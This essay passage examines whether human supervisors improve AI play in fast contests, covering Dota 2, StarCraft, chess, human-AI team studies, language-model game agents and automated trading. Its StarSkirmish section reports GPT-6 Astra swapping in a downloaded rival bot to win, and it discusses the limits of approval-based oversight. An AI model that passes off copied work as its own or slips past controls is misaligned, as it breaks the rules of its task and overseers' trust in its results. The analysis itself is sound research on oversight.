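OpenAI let people and copies of OpenAI Five play on the same team. At the event where the program beat OG, Sheever and Blitz played against Capitalist and ODPixel, all well-known Dota 2 figures, with three copies of the program completing each team. OpenAI had considered a cooperative match at The International the year before, but had assumed that it would take special training. The program needed none, although it had only trained with copies of itself as teammates.

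Players liked having the program as a teammate. Testers told OpenAI that they felt supported and learned from it. Sheever described a teammate that sacrificed its hero to help, as if it believed Sheever had a plan, "and then obviously I didn't." A program that has only played with teammates as good as itself may well act as though a human will follow up an attack as quickly as those teammates would.

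WIN.gg reported that 18,689 people played in this mode in the public Arena, more than the 15,019 who played against the program. It gives no win rates for the cooperative games, but they would be of little use if both teams were mixed, as they were at the event, because one mixed team wins whenever the other loses. Each human played one hero, and nobody supervised the program's heroes or could veto their actions.

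### Mixed teams in *Honor of Kings*

*Towards Effective and Interpretable Human-Agent Collaboration in MOBA Games* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to the missing comparison because the opponent was always a team of five AI agents. The study used *Honor of Kings*, a mobile game much like Dota 2, and recruited 30 experienced players, half from the top 1% and half from the top 30%. They played in teams with one to three humans, and agents filled the other places.

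Some agents ignored their human teammates, while others could exchange commands with them. A command sends a hero to one of 144 squares on the map for about 20 seconds. An agent that accepts a person's command goes to the square but chooses its own actions there.

| Humans on the team | Win rate with agents that ignored commands | Win rate with agents that exchanged commands |
|---|---|---|
| One, from the top 30% | 23% | 37% |
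| One, from the top 1% | 42% | 54% |
| Two, from the top 1% | 26% | 39% |
| Three, from the top 1% | 8% | 18% |

The opponent was a team of the agents that ignored commands, so five of the same agents would win half their games against it. Replacing one of the five with a player from the top 1% lowered the win rate to 42%, and replacing three lowered it to 8%. The agents already controlled their heroes better than such players, so the drop comes mostly from having humans do the fast work. A supervisor who left the clicking to the agents would avoid that drop.

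Exchanging commands raised the win rate by 10 to 14 points in every row. If the players divided their games evenly among the types of agent, each one-human figure is based on about 100 games and could be off by ten points either way, but improvement in all four rows is unlikely to be due to luck. The agents also sent suggestions to the humans, and the best players followed 78.5% of them, so part of the improvement may come from the agents directing the humans.

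The 54% does not show that a skilled human and four agents are better than five agents. When five of the communicating agents could send commands to one another, they did about ten points better against the same opponent than agents that ignored commands, which puts them near 60%. The comparison is imperfect because the agents in the games with humans could not send commands to each other, but it gives no evidence that the human helped.

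Gao and colleagues also tested agents that chose at random which commands to follow. With one top player on the team, these agents won 28% of games, compared with 42% for agents that ignored the human. The successful agents had learned to estimate how useful each command was, and they followed 73% of commands from the top players and 61% from the others. So human direction helped when the agents were free to refuse it, but that freedom makes the human closer to an adviser than a supervisor, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use direction as a means of control.

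*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a later experiment with the same game, asked 30 players what they wanted from a match. A high personal score got more votes than winning. The team then trained agents to help a human teammate reach such personal goals. Players from the top 1% won 46.7% of games with these agents and 52% with ordinary ones, while other players won 30% and 34%, respectively. Both groups still preferred the agents trained to help them.

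Differences of four or five points could be due to chance in samples of this size, but simulations with 10,000 games per agent also showed a slight drop. A cruder version of the training did much worse, producing agents that followed their human partner around for the whole game. All of this loss comes from giving the agents a second aim besides winning, not from waiting.

### An assistant for StarCraft II

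*Adaptive Command* (Ma, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system closer to a supervised program for StarCraft II. A player discusses strategy aloud with a language model, which proposes a change of plan. Once the player approves, the system adjusts a behaviour tree, a hand-written hierarchy of rules that turns the plan into commands. The tree keeps issuing commands during the conversation, so the game does not stop for approval, and the player can still use the mouse and keyboard.

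Twelve people each played three games with the assistant and three without, against the game's built-in "Very Hard" opponent.

| Players | Won without the assistant | Won with the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Four novices | 0% | 42% |
| Four intermediate players | 58% | 75% |
| Four experts | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage covers twelve games. The novices went from no wins to five, which is probably a real effect. The intermediate players went from seven wins to nine, which could easily be luck. The experts could not improve on a perfect record, and they gave the assistant the lowest helpfulness rating, 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.7 from the novices.

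Ma and colleagues show that the tool helps a weak player, but their experiment had no condition in which the system played alone, so the results don't establish whether the system does better with the player or without. The novices made the behaviour tree worse if it would have beaten the built-in opponent in, say, 60% of games by itself, and better if it would have won 20%.

### Advanced chess

Chess has a longer record of people working with programs stronger than themselves. In advanced or "freestyle" chess, a person may consult engines, programs that search for and rate moves, before deciding what to play. Organisers in León, Spain, held such events for some of the world's best players between 1998 and 2002, and eight larger tournaments followed online from 2005 to 2008.

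In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, the computer scientist Kenneth Regan compared 850 performances in online freestyle tournaments with 849 from the same years by engines playing alone. He judged the moves with Stockfish 4, a later and stronger engine. Freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places when performances were ranked by how often they matched the move Stockfish rated best, but their average error was slightly larger than the engines'.

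The two results are compatible, since a team can usually find the best move and still make a few serious mistakes. The engines with the smallest errors mostly had more time, two hours for the first 40 moves, while the freestyle players had 60 to 90 minutes plus a few seconds per move. So at that time a human with an engine played about as well as an engine with more time. Regan judged the quality of moves, not the results of games between the two groups, so this is weaker evidence than a match would be.

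In these tournaments, the human and the engine shared one clock. The results do not show whether a team did badly because it was slow or because its human overruled good moves.

### When time is plentiful

Correspondence chess removes the time pressure. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) permits engines, and its standard limit gives each player 50 days for every ten moves. A person can spend an evening on a move and still leave the engine running for days. If slowness were the only reason humans add nothing to an engine's play, they should improve it here.

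For a while, correspondence chess players working with engines could find strong moves that the engines missed on their own. *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* describes two examples from Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship. In one game, the engines of the day favoured castling, which led to an endgame with an extra pawn. Edwards saw that the opponent could block that endgame completely, and chose a rook move that led to a different endgame, where the win was too far ahead for the engines to calculate. In a game from 2017, Edwards played a new move that at first appeared to lose a piece. An engine confirmed that the move was good once a person had directed it to analyse the move.

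Leonardo Ljubicic, the champion crowned in 2016, likewise credited success to having the patience to feed the computer more good ideas than the opponent does. Ljubicic won four of 16 games and lost none, but 87% of the games in that final were draws, according to The Washington Times (2016).

Decisive games then nearly disappeared. Four finals later, Edwards won the final that ended in 2022 with two wins. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) attributes one to an opponent's apparent slip in entering a move and the other to a player who forfeited almost every game. Excluding such cases, the remaining 120 games produced one ordinary win. Edwards spent thousands of hours trying to win another game by slowly drawing the opponent's pawns forward, but the plan needed more than 50 moves without a capture or pawn move, and the rules allow a draw after 50.

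In the following final, 126 of 136 games ended in draws. The other ten were wins over a former champion who died during the event, and the ten winners shared the title (Tani, 2025, *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*). The current final began in December 2024 with only 15 players because the organisers could not find 17 qualified people willing to play. When Tani reported in 2026, 54% of its games had finished, all as draws.

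Edwards blames engines that evaluate positions with neural networks, which became widespread in the early 2020s. Human ideas thus seem to have stopped deciding top-level games sometime between 2017 and 2022. The decline was gradual, though, and the draw rate was already high before the new engines arrived.

The draws suggest that it no longer matters much which human is in charge. Some players used to win because they found more good ideas than others, but now even a world champion's thousands of hours make no visible difference. The draws do not prove that the humans add nothing, because both sides have a person and an engine, and the games would still be drawn if every finalist improved the engine's play equally. An engine playing alone in the final would settle the question, but the championship has no such finalist.

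Another explanation, besides weak humans, is that chess is very probably a draw with good play on both sides. Once engines defend almost perfectly, neither a person nor a better engine can gain much. Organisers are trying to get round this. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) reports that draws make up about 98% of games in many tournaments, and describes a trial event that gives unequal points for some draws. Another trial uses openings chosen by the organisers of an engine championship. If some humans still steer their engines better than others, unbalanced positions or finer scoring may reveal it.

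In correspondence chess, people have all the time they want and still contribute little, so speed cannot be the only thing limiting them. Keeping a person in charge also barely weakens play, since a player who simply approves the engine's choices will draw with the best in the world. When a contest is slow enough, a human can keep the final say without losing, provided they rarely overrule the AI.

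No StarCraft program is close to perfect play, and professionals have kept finding ways to beat strong ones. A human supervising a StarCraft II program therefore has more to correct than in chess, but much less time to do it.

### Experiments on human-AI teams

Researchers have tested people working with AI on many other tasks, usually without an opponent. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. Every experiment measured humans alone, AI alone and the two together. The review reports differences as Hedges' *g*, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation of the scores.

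Combinations did better than humans alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The average depended heavily on who was stronger:

| Stronger when working alone | Combination compared with the stronger one |
|---|---|
| Human | *g* = +0.46 |
| AI | *g* = −0.54 |

If scores follow a normal distribution, a *g* of −0.54 means the average human-AI combination beats about 29% of the results for AI alone.

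Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two experiments that had the same design and equally accurate AIs. In the first, the AI spotted fake hotel reviews 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. In the second, which involved classifying photographs of birds, the AI again scored 73%, but people scored 81% and the combination 90%. The review's explanation is that people who are better at a task also know better when to trust the AI, while those who are worse overrule it at the wrong times.

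In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a human in the loop does. Taking time to think does no harm in the hotel and bird tasks, so the loss there comes from judgment, not delay. A person approving StarCraft micro would face both problems, because the program is stronger, the choice is among a fixed set of options, and the position changes during the review.

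Planning may be a better fit for people. In open-ended creation tasks, such as producing a text or an image, humans and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (*g* = 0.19), but there were so few results that the true effect could be zero. Writing an opening plan before a match is loosely similar to these tasks, and more similar than approving an attack order is.

The AI in those studies was mostly of an older kind. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on AI oversight, notes that the review's studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no overall loss or gain. This might have meant that the losses were fading, but a much larger update makes that less likely. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, which produces content such as text and images. Combinations of humans and AI again did better than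 humans alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.35). The loss has not gone away, though it may not have grown, since the uncertainty ranges of the old and new estimates overlap.

Only 171 of the update's 1,955 results come from experiments that also tested the AI alone. The gap in the evidence from games is therefore common in other fields too, where most researchers test whether AI helps people but not whether people help the AI.

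The update also found better results where humans and AI handled different parts of a task, which would favour a player who sets the strategy and lets a program carry it out. The evidence is still limited. Vaccaro and colleagues call the finding exploratory because experiments that divide the work may also differ in other ways. The 2024 review had only three experiments with a fixed division of labour, too few to show an effect. The software may also have misread some papers, and people checked only 30 at each stage.

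### What a supervisor could add

On this evidence, a supervisor improves a program's play only by adding information the program lacks. In a real-time strategy game, that information is most likely to be what happened in earlier games. A team that found a weakness in OpenAI Five could exploit it again in the next public game, but a human supervisor would notice the second time. A supervisor would also notice repetition within a game. When MaNa repeatedly raided AlphaStar's base, one order to build a Phoenix might have been enough to stop the raids.

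The value of a human supervisor depends on how often opponents find a weakness. OpenAI Five lost 0.6% of its public games, so a perfect supervisor could have raised its win rate by at most 0.6 percentage points, and any delay that lowered the win rate by more than that would have made the team worse. WIN.gg reports that about 459 games passed before the first human victory. A supervisor would have had nothing to fix in any of them and would probably have stopped paying attention.

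A human supervisor is more likely to help against opponents who study the program. Suppose a program wins 50% of its games normally but only 10% against a known exploit, and a supervisor can block the exploit but lowers the win rate to 45% in every game. Supervision then raises the overall win rate if opponents use the exploit in more than one game in eight. These numbers are invented, but a rate like that is plausible in a long match, since the professionals who played 20 games each against ROA-Star won more often as they learned how it played.

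A person can also usefully change a failing plan, because plans last for minutes and a ten-second decision still comes in time. On the public server, AlphaStar often kept to a plan that was not working. However, the supervisor has to recognise the failure correctly, and a weaker player may abandon a plan that was about to succeed. Going by the hotel reviews, a novice supervising a Grandmaster-level program would probably do more harm than good, while a professional might help.

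The case for letting a person time an attack is weaker. The right moment depends on the exact strength of both armies, which a program can compare instantly but a person has to estimate. In *Honor of Kings*, skilled players' commands about where to go next seemed to help, but the agents filtered them first. A person would help more when the timing depends on an opponent's habits, such as always leaving the base undefended at the same stage of the game.

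Much of this advice can wait until after the game. A supervisor could study the recording of each game, spot a repeated exploit and change the program's instructions before the next game. The program would then play at full speed, with no delay for the opponent to use. Someone needs to step in during play only when an exploit appears for the first time in a single game that matters.

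## Fast execution under slow human direction

A supervisor can change a program's instructions between games without slowing its play. The main reply to the argument from speed is that a narrow program can likewise act within milliseconds while people choose its goals, set its limits and update it over minutes, days or months. OpenAI Five partly worked this way, since people wrote its rules for buying items before any match began. The reply succeeds only if little is lost by leaving the slow decisions to people, and if people who make only those decisions still have real control.

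### Drexler's AI services

Eric Drexler, then an engineer at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, developed this reply at greatest length in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He objects to picturing advanced AI as a single mind that pursues its own goals. Developers mostly produce systems that perform tasks, and he calls these systems services. A service does a bounded job with bounded resources and delivers the result. A translation service may need to know a great deal about the world, but it only translates.

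A large enough collection of services could do anything a general agent can, including developing new services. Agents would then be one product among many, and progress in AI would not depend on them. In a talk published by EA Global (2018), Drexler predicted that developers would use each new technique in AI research, so that the technology would improve "at AI speed" without any single system rewriting itself.

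Drexler answers the worry that oversight slows everything down by separating two kinds of work. Basic AI research, which sets the pace of progress, needs little human guidance. Developing an application needs a lot, because someone has to say what the application should do, but that guidance is part of the job rather than an added delay. Baumann (2020), in *Summary of Eric Drexler’s work on reframing AI safety*, adds that Drexler thinks people might keep control of high-level strategic decisions. Baumann finds the key ideas useful but thinks Drexler's texts often suggest too much certainty.

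A real-time strategy game is a hard case for this proposal because its tasks depend on one another from second to second. A service that controls the army needs information about available resources and incoming reinforcements. Something must coordinate the services quickly, and a fast coordinator that decides what all the others do is hard to tell apart from an agent. Drexler's model also doesn't rule out a rival who builds an agent anyway, and it predicts that dangerous agents will become fairly easy to build.

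### Barak and Edelman on long-term plans

In a reply to Gwern, the computer scientist Boaz Barak agreed that people will build agents and find them useful. Barak does not believe that a human must always be in the loop, or that tools alone would bring the same economic benefits. The two disagree about where an AI system's intelligence comes from. Barak argued that training a language model to predict text, which takes about 99.9% of the computing, produces most of its intelligence, and that a light adapter then turns the model into a chatbot or an agent. Training at that scale takes trillions of small adjustments, far too many to make by acting and waiting for a reward each time.

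If this is right, people can use the same model without the adapter that makes it an agent, and lose little intelligence. But a light adapter is easy to add, so a competitor can turn the tool into an agent. The 99.9% figure also describes an older generation of models. Developers now spend a much larger share of their computing on reinforcement learning, in which models do learn by acting.

In a separate argument from 2022, Barak and Benjamin Edelman said that to take control away from people, an AI with long-term goals would have to beat people who have AI tools of their own, and those tools need only be good at short-term tasks. They doubt that such an AI would have much of an advantage, because the world is too unpredictable for extra intelligence to help much with years-long plans.

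OpenAI Five gained less and less from longer horizons, which loosely fits this, but OpenAI did not test horizons beyond twelve minutes. By Barak and Edelman's standard, a whole StarCraft match is a short-term task, so people could leave it entirely to a machine and still decide what the machine is for. Barak and Edelman's argument therefore gives no reason to expect a human strategist to be useful during a match.

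### If strategy speeds up too

All these replies depend on the important decisions being slow. A company can review its strategy every few months because its rivals take about as long to change theirs. If a rival's AI could make good changes to its strategy every minute, the company's leaders would be too slow to keep up, like someone approving each command in a battle.

Supervision may already have become a formality before that point. Someone who has to approve plans faster than they can understand them has no real control, even if nothing happens without their approval. Anthropic's testers let most of the planted dangerous commands through, even though those were short enough to read in a few seconds.

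Limits can partly solve this problem because, unlike approvals, they can work at machine speed. DeepMind set AlphaStar's action limit once, and software then enforced it in every game without further human approval. The weakness of such limits is that people have to foresee what they will need to forbid.

### Language models playing live

Language models are a useful test because they can plan in words but act slowly. In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI play one another in 171 matches of *Brood War*, the expansion to the original StarCraft. The game kept running while they generated their moves. The ten most successful systems averaged 8 to 26 actions a minute.

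None of the models played above beginner level. Swerdlow thinks a human beginner could have beaten every one of them by building armed towers near its base. Older models tended to play as if the game had turns, and opponents destroyed them while they were still reasoning. In one 43-minute game, xAI's Grok 4.6 sent only six batches of commands and never produced a unit that could fight. Some models did well by sending a single worker to harass the enemy, because the opposing model would spend dozens of seconds reasoning about how to respond.

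Swerdlow ran some models at several settings for how much they reason before acting:

| OpenAI model | Reasoning setting | Actions per minute | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra | Low | 25.7 | 14 of 18 |
| Astra | Medium | 17.2 | 16 of 18 |
| Astra | Extra high | 12.6 | 18 of 18 |
| 5.6 Sol | Low | 18.1 | 12 of 18 |
| 5.6 Sol | Medium | 10.1 | 13 of 18 |
| 5.6 Sol | Extra high | 8.0 | 11 of 18 |

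Astra won more often when it reasoned more, even though it acted half as often. With 18 games per setting, the difference between 14 wins and 18 could be luck. But there is no sign that acting more often helped, at least when all the opponents were slow.

Slow clicking also can't fully explain why the models played so badly. The slowest AlphaStar agent in DeepMind's ablation was limited to 26 actions a minute, and its rating implies it would beat StarCraft II's built-in elite opponent in about 96% of games. The comparison is loose, because *Brood War* takes more commands to move an army and the two action counts may be defined differently. The AlphaStar agent could also respond to an attack almost at once, while the language models might be in the middle of a long chain of reasoning. Their delay and poor judgment probably hurt them more than how few commands they gave.

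Human direction seemed to help. The project began as a version of the game that people could play only by instructing an AI agent. Some of Swerdlow's friends did surprisingly well at it, though they had hardly played StarCraft before. They said they had simply asked their agent to attack, and it had built a small army and attacked.

When playing alone, OpenAI's coding agent Codex often divided the work among subagents for the economy, army production and army control. The subagents shared little information, so the one controlling the army sent each new unit into battle alone while the others were planning a larger force. When Swerdlow helped direct it, Codex got its subagents to work together and timed its attacks much better.

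This is one person's impression, and Swerdlow gives no win rates for the directed games. It is plausible, though, because even a casual player knows to wait until an army is large enough before attacking, and these models did not wait. The same help would benefit a program less if it already timed its attacks well.

The subagents also show the problem with dividing a game into services. Each did its own job, but the subagents were not coordinated, so the army was wasted. They were copies of a general model that had not been trained for their roles, so a better-designed set of services might avoid this.

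### A slow planner and a fast controller

Several research groups have tried to keep language models from losing while they reason by running two models at once. *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments* (Wen, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called AgileThinker. One model reasons continuously about a plan. A second must choose an action before each game update, using the latest position and whatever the first has written so far, whereas earlier designs had to wait for a complete plan.

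Wen and colleagues tested the system on three simple games: crossing a busy road, steering a snake towards food, and cooking with a partner. They scored each game from 0 to 1:

| Game | Fast model alone | Planner alone | AgileThinker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossing the road | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Snake | 0.37 | 0.04 | 0.45 |
| Cooking | 0.57 | 0.00 | 0.89 |

The planner alone acted on outdated positions. In one example, the snake moved while the planner was still computing, then followed the old plan into a wall. The fast model alone steered toward the nearest food and trapped the snake. Together they did much better in two of the games and slightly better in the third.

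These games were only technically real-time, because they updated once every six minutes. StarCraft II updates about 8,000 times in that period. The experiment supports the division of labour but provides little evidence about whether language models can keep up with a fast game.

*JEV-Star* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar division in full games of StarCraft II. The fast model, a commercial one called JEV, picks one option from a list, typically in 0.42 seconds. The slow model, GPT-6 Astra, typically takes 27.6 seconds to write a plan and revises it about once a minute. Ordinary code turns JEV's choices into orders for individual units and decides where to place buildings.

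The combined system won all four of its games against built-in opponents that do not cheat, including two against the strongest of them. It lost its one game against an opponent with extra vision of the map. Beating the built-in opponents is a modest standard, since even the AlphaStar agent that only imitated humans usually beat the elite one.

JEV alone had done far worse. It failed to beat the second-weakest opponent in 20 minutes and never built a second base. A base costs 400 minerals, and the software showed JEV only the options it could currently afford. JEV kept buying cheaper things and never had more than 335 minerals, so the option to build a base never appeared. It also switched from attack to retreat within two seconds on five occasions.

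GPT-6's plans fixed this because the software made them binding. When a plan called for a new base, the code hid lower-priority purchases until there was enough money for it. Attacks had a minimum duration, and the sudden reversals stopped. But Ma and colleagues also improved the list of options and the execution of orders between the two versions, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from planning.

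JEV chose to wait in 68% of its decisions in the four wins. Its other decisions came to about 17 commands a minute, within the range of the beginners in *Brood War Bench*. One command can produce many orders, and a single decision to attack sent out 24 within a second. A system can therefore make few decisions and still play a reasonable game if ordinary code carries them out.

The fast part was much weaker in combat. Ma and colleagues also tested the system in 105 small battles, with the game waiting for each decision, and it won only seven. Unlike AlphaStar with its Stalkers, JEV often kept a unit attacking under pressure when it should have stepped back while its weapon reloaded.

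### Putting a person between planner and controller

JEV-Star has an obvious place for a human supervisor, who could read each of GPT-6's plans before JEV receives it. In Ma and colleagues' *Adaptive Command* experiment, a player similarly approved changes of strategy while hand-written rules kept the game going. GPT-6's plans are readable, at least to someone who knows the game. In one, GPT-6 told JEV to "start the natural around 19 workers before filling army ceilings", meaning that it should build its second base before spending heavily on soldiers.

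GPT-6 produced 62 plans in the 53 minutes of the four wins, or one every 51 seconds. If a supervisor took ten seconds to read each plan, JEV would keep playing under the old one in the meantime. The new plan would take effect about 38 seconds after the position it was based on instead of 28, which is 1.4 times as long. In one of the games against the strongest opponent, the decisive attack would have begun ten seconds later, which probably would not have changed the result.

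A faster planner would change this, because a fixed review time slows a faster system proportionally more. If GPT-6 needed 2.8 seconds to plan, the same ten-second review would make the whole process 4.6 times as long. The supervisor would then be the slowest part of the system at the level of strategy as well. How much this matters depends on how quickly plans go out of date. An instruction to build a second base stays sensible for a minute or more, but a decision to attack an undefended base may not.

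Removing the supervisor would also save money. The models cost an average of $3.71 per game. A supervisor paid $20 an hour would add about $4.40, more than doubling the cost, even if the reviews never caused a loss.

Approving the plan doesn't determine what happens either. In the game with the plan quoted above, JEV built the second base when it had 22 workers, not 19, though the difference was harmless. The rule that showed JEV only what it could afford was more worrying. It seemed a harmless way to prevent impossible orders, but it hid the most important investment in the game from JEV. Someone who sets limits in advance can weaken a program in ways that only become clear when its games are studied afterwards.

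### One model that learns when to think

The split between planner and controller may be temporary. Schneider, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in Real-Time*, trained a single small language model to decide how long to think. They measured time in tokens, the pieces of text a model generates, and advanced the game every 50 to 400 tokens whether or not the model had chosen an action.

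The model trained in games that kept running while it reasoned. It received each new position during its reasoning, so it could revise its decision, and the games gradually sped up over the course of training. In Snake at the fastest setting, a model trained only in games that paused while it reasoned scored 0.02. Training under time pressure raised the score to 0.55, adding the updates during reasoning raised it to 0.60, and gradually increasing the speed raised it to 0.85.

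On tasks not seen in training, the full method averaged 83% of the available reward across all speeds, while AgileThinker averaged 18%. The comparison put AgileThinker at a disadvantage because it had to use a small model trained without time pressure, in games that allowed at most a tenth as many tokens per step as those it was designed for. The result still suggests that a model can learn to balance thinking and acting better than a fixed division between two models allows.

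Combining planning and action in a single model would make supervision harder. In a two-part system, one model passes the plan to the other in words, and a person can read it on the way. A single model that acts after two seconds of reasoning may never write down a plan that lasts long enough to review. If single models prove stronger, developers who want a person to approve strategy will have to give up some performance to keep the plan separate.

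### Groktimus

Companies are still using the two-part design. Imperatrice (2026) reported in *L'IA de Tesla et SpaceX a passé trois heures à jouer* that Tesla and SpaceX broadcast an AI called Groktimus playing the action game *Diablo IV* for three hours on 1 December 2026. According to henry (2026), in *刚刚，马斯克AI拿“FSD”直播打《暗黑4》，自动驾驶变自动代打！*, Groktimus works from the screen image and sends mouse and keyboard input, with no access to the game's internal data. A small, fast network processes the last five seconds of video and controls the character, while a larger Grok model develops the character and plans tactics.

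Groktimus played alongside three people on "Hard" difficulty, fought monsters, completed an objective and returned to town for the reward. Most earlier programs that operate a computer take a screenshot, choose an action, carry it out and repeat, which is too slow for a game like this. The broadcast is therefore good evidence that a general model can direct play in real time if a faster network carries out the actions.

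The broadcast is much weaker evidence about competition. The enemies were game-controlled monsters, and neither report gives reaction times or compares Groktimus with human players. Some viewers doubted that it had played unaided, and some Korean viewers thought a person had briefly taken over. A panel on the screen displayed the keys and clicks reaching the game, but this could not prove that the model had produced them. If a person did take over, the broadcast demonstrated supervised AI, but without a record of when and why the person stepped in, it would not show how much the supervision helped.

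### Programs written before the match

Programmers have entered hand-written bots in StarCraft competitions since 2010, as Churchill's *A History of Starcraft AI Competitions (and UAlbertaBot)* recounts. They decide on the strategy over months, and the bot then plays at machine speed without them. The bots did poorly against people, as Song Byung-gu's quick wins showed, because they could not adapt well to what their programmers had not foreseen.

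Language models can now write such bots too. *StarSkirmish Bench* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model one hour to write a *Brood War* bot in C++. During that hour, the model can play practice games, read reports on them and improve its code. The bot then plays without further help from the model, so the model's thinking time doesn't slow it down during a match. This avoids the problem that ruined many games in *Brood War Bench*.

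Wen and colleagues had found reasons to doubt this would work well. Their planner did better writing a short program than a list of moves in the road-crossing game, where a simple method is enough. It did worse in the other two games, which required searching ahead or guessing a partner's intentions, both of which are needed in StarCraft.

StarSkirmish includes human-written bots, unlike an earlier contest, LLM Skirmish, which only set the models' scripts against each other. In the second version of the StarSkirmish benchmark, published in October 2026, McPheeters had each model write five bots, and each bot played 18 games against every opponent on a fixed list. GPT-6 Astra came first among the models, but it won only 7% of its games (about 19 of 270) against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain.

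Both sides in these games act at machine speed, so faster clicking does not explain the result. The human-written bots had better instructions and far more work behind them. Stardust dates from 2020, while the AI model had only an hour. Still, the result shows that people who take no part in a match can direct a program well enough to beat one that a leading AI model directed in the same way.

The best predictor of a model's score was how many practice games it played against the strongest opponents. GPT-6 Astra began playing them early in the hour, while it was still losing. Several weaker models rarely or never played them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was an exception and scored fairly well after practising almost entirely against weaker bots.

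Moving human review to the design stage still carries a speed penalty, but the disadvantage would build up over a season instead of within a match. If a model takes an hour to produce a new version and a person takes another hour to check it, the bot improves half as often as a rival's unchecked one.

### The downloaded bot

An incident during a live StarSkirmish event on 2 October 2026 shows what a reviewer can catch while a model is developing a bot. GPT-6 Astra's bot kept losing to human-written ones. The model then downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest human-written bots, and entered it in place of its own, Kotzer (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*. McPheeters restored an earlier version of the model's code, let it continue, and said a few hours later that it could now beat top-tier bots without the copied code. In the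 benchmark two weeks later, the model had only an hour to work and won 7% of its games against top-tier bots.

Approving commands during the match would not have prevented this. Every order Stardust gave was a normal, legal move, so a supervisor judging the moves one by one would have seen only better play. The problem was where the program came from, which is visible in the files and in the record of what the model did. McPheeters could undo the change without slowing any games.

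A reviewer still needs to know what to look for. The rules let models read the code of three demonstration bots and use two standard libraries, so some borrowing was acceptable. A wholesale copy is easy to distinguish from acceptable borrowing when the copied bot is famous and the event has an audience. Copying would be harder to identify if a model had taken only Stardust's combat method and rewritten it.

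McPheeters also set a limit that needs no reviewer to enforce it. In the October benchmark, the models had no internet access while they worked, so none could download a rival's bot, however many versions they produced in the hour.

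## Fast contests outside games

Brokers and armed forces also set limits in advance so that machines can act without waiting for approval, but their mistakes cost more than a lost match. How far the lessons of StarCraft II and Dota 2 apply to them depends on what the contests have in common. Four features of the games favoured autonomous programs:

- Winning was easy to define, so developers could turn it into a reward.
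- Programs could practise in simulation almost without limit.
- Defeats did no harm, however many a program needed to learn from.
- The rules stayed the same from one update to the next.

A contest can be as fast as StarCraft without having any of these features. Waiting for a human is just as much of a disadvantage in such a contest, but training a program to act without one is harder, and the program's failures may ruin a firm or kill someone.

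### Trading

Automated trading systems send orders far faster than anyone could read them, so people do not approve each one. Firms do face the pressure in Gwern's example of a trading algorithm slowed by its overseer, but regulators have not let them simply drop the overseer. In the United States, the market access rule, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2010, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and any order that would take the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. People choose the limits and review the controls at least once a year, while software applies the controls to each order.

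In automated trading, profit is as clear a measure of success as winning is in a game. Practice on recorded prices is less reliable than practice in a game, because those prices do not react to a new program's orders. Failures also lose real money, as the broker Knight Capital found on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings, explains what went wrong.

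Knight's router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. Before that day, a technician installed new code on only seven of the router's eight servers, and nobody checked. The eighth still held code for a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new code reused the signal that had once switched this function on. The function originally stopped once it had filled an order, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest, so the eighth server kept sending orders without end.

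In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had mistakenly sold another $3.15 billion. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior staff noticed large positions building up in one account as the market opened. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic halt at the limit would have stopped the trading almost at once. The monitoring tool sent no automatic alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

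Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which set off the old function on those as well.

The losses averaged about $10 million a minute. At that pace, disconnecting the router after five minutes would have limited them to about $50 million. A person can easily act within five minutes, so slow human reactions explain only a small part of the loss. The staff had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, and they spent the time diagnosing the fault.

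Approving orders would not have helped either. The 212 customer orders were legitimate, and nobody could have read the 1,500 or so trades a second that followed. The SEC concluded that having someone double-check the earlier installation could have prevented the whole event. In the hour and a half or so before the market opened, Knight's system also sent staff 97 emails about the error, but nobody had set these up as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

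One of Knight's automatic limits capped how far an order's price could be from the market price, but it didn't stop millions of unwanted orders at ordinary prices. In 2011 Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million when a trading desk kept using test data after the market opened. It fixed only the system involved, which left the router unprotected.

The SEC (2013) announced that Knight would pay $12 million to settle the case, the first it had brought under the market access rule.

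### The AlphaDogfight trials

Air combat is just as fast, and a mistake can kill the pilot. In 2020 the US military's research agency, DARPA, held a contest for programs that flew simulated F-16 fighters against each other at close range, using only guns. DeMay, White and colleagues (2022), whose laboratory ran the event, describe it in *AlphaDogfight Trials*. The winning program, built by a small company, Heron Systems, then beat a human F-16 pilot with the call sign Banger 5–0.

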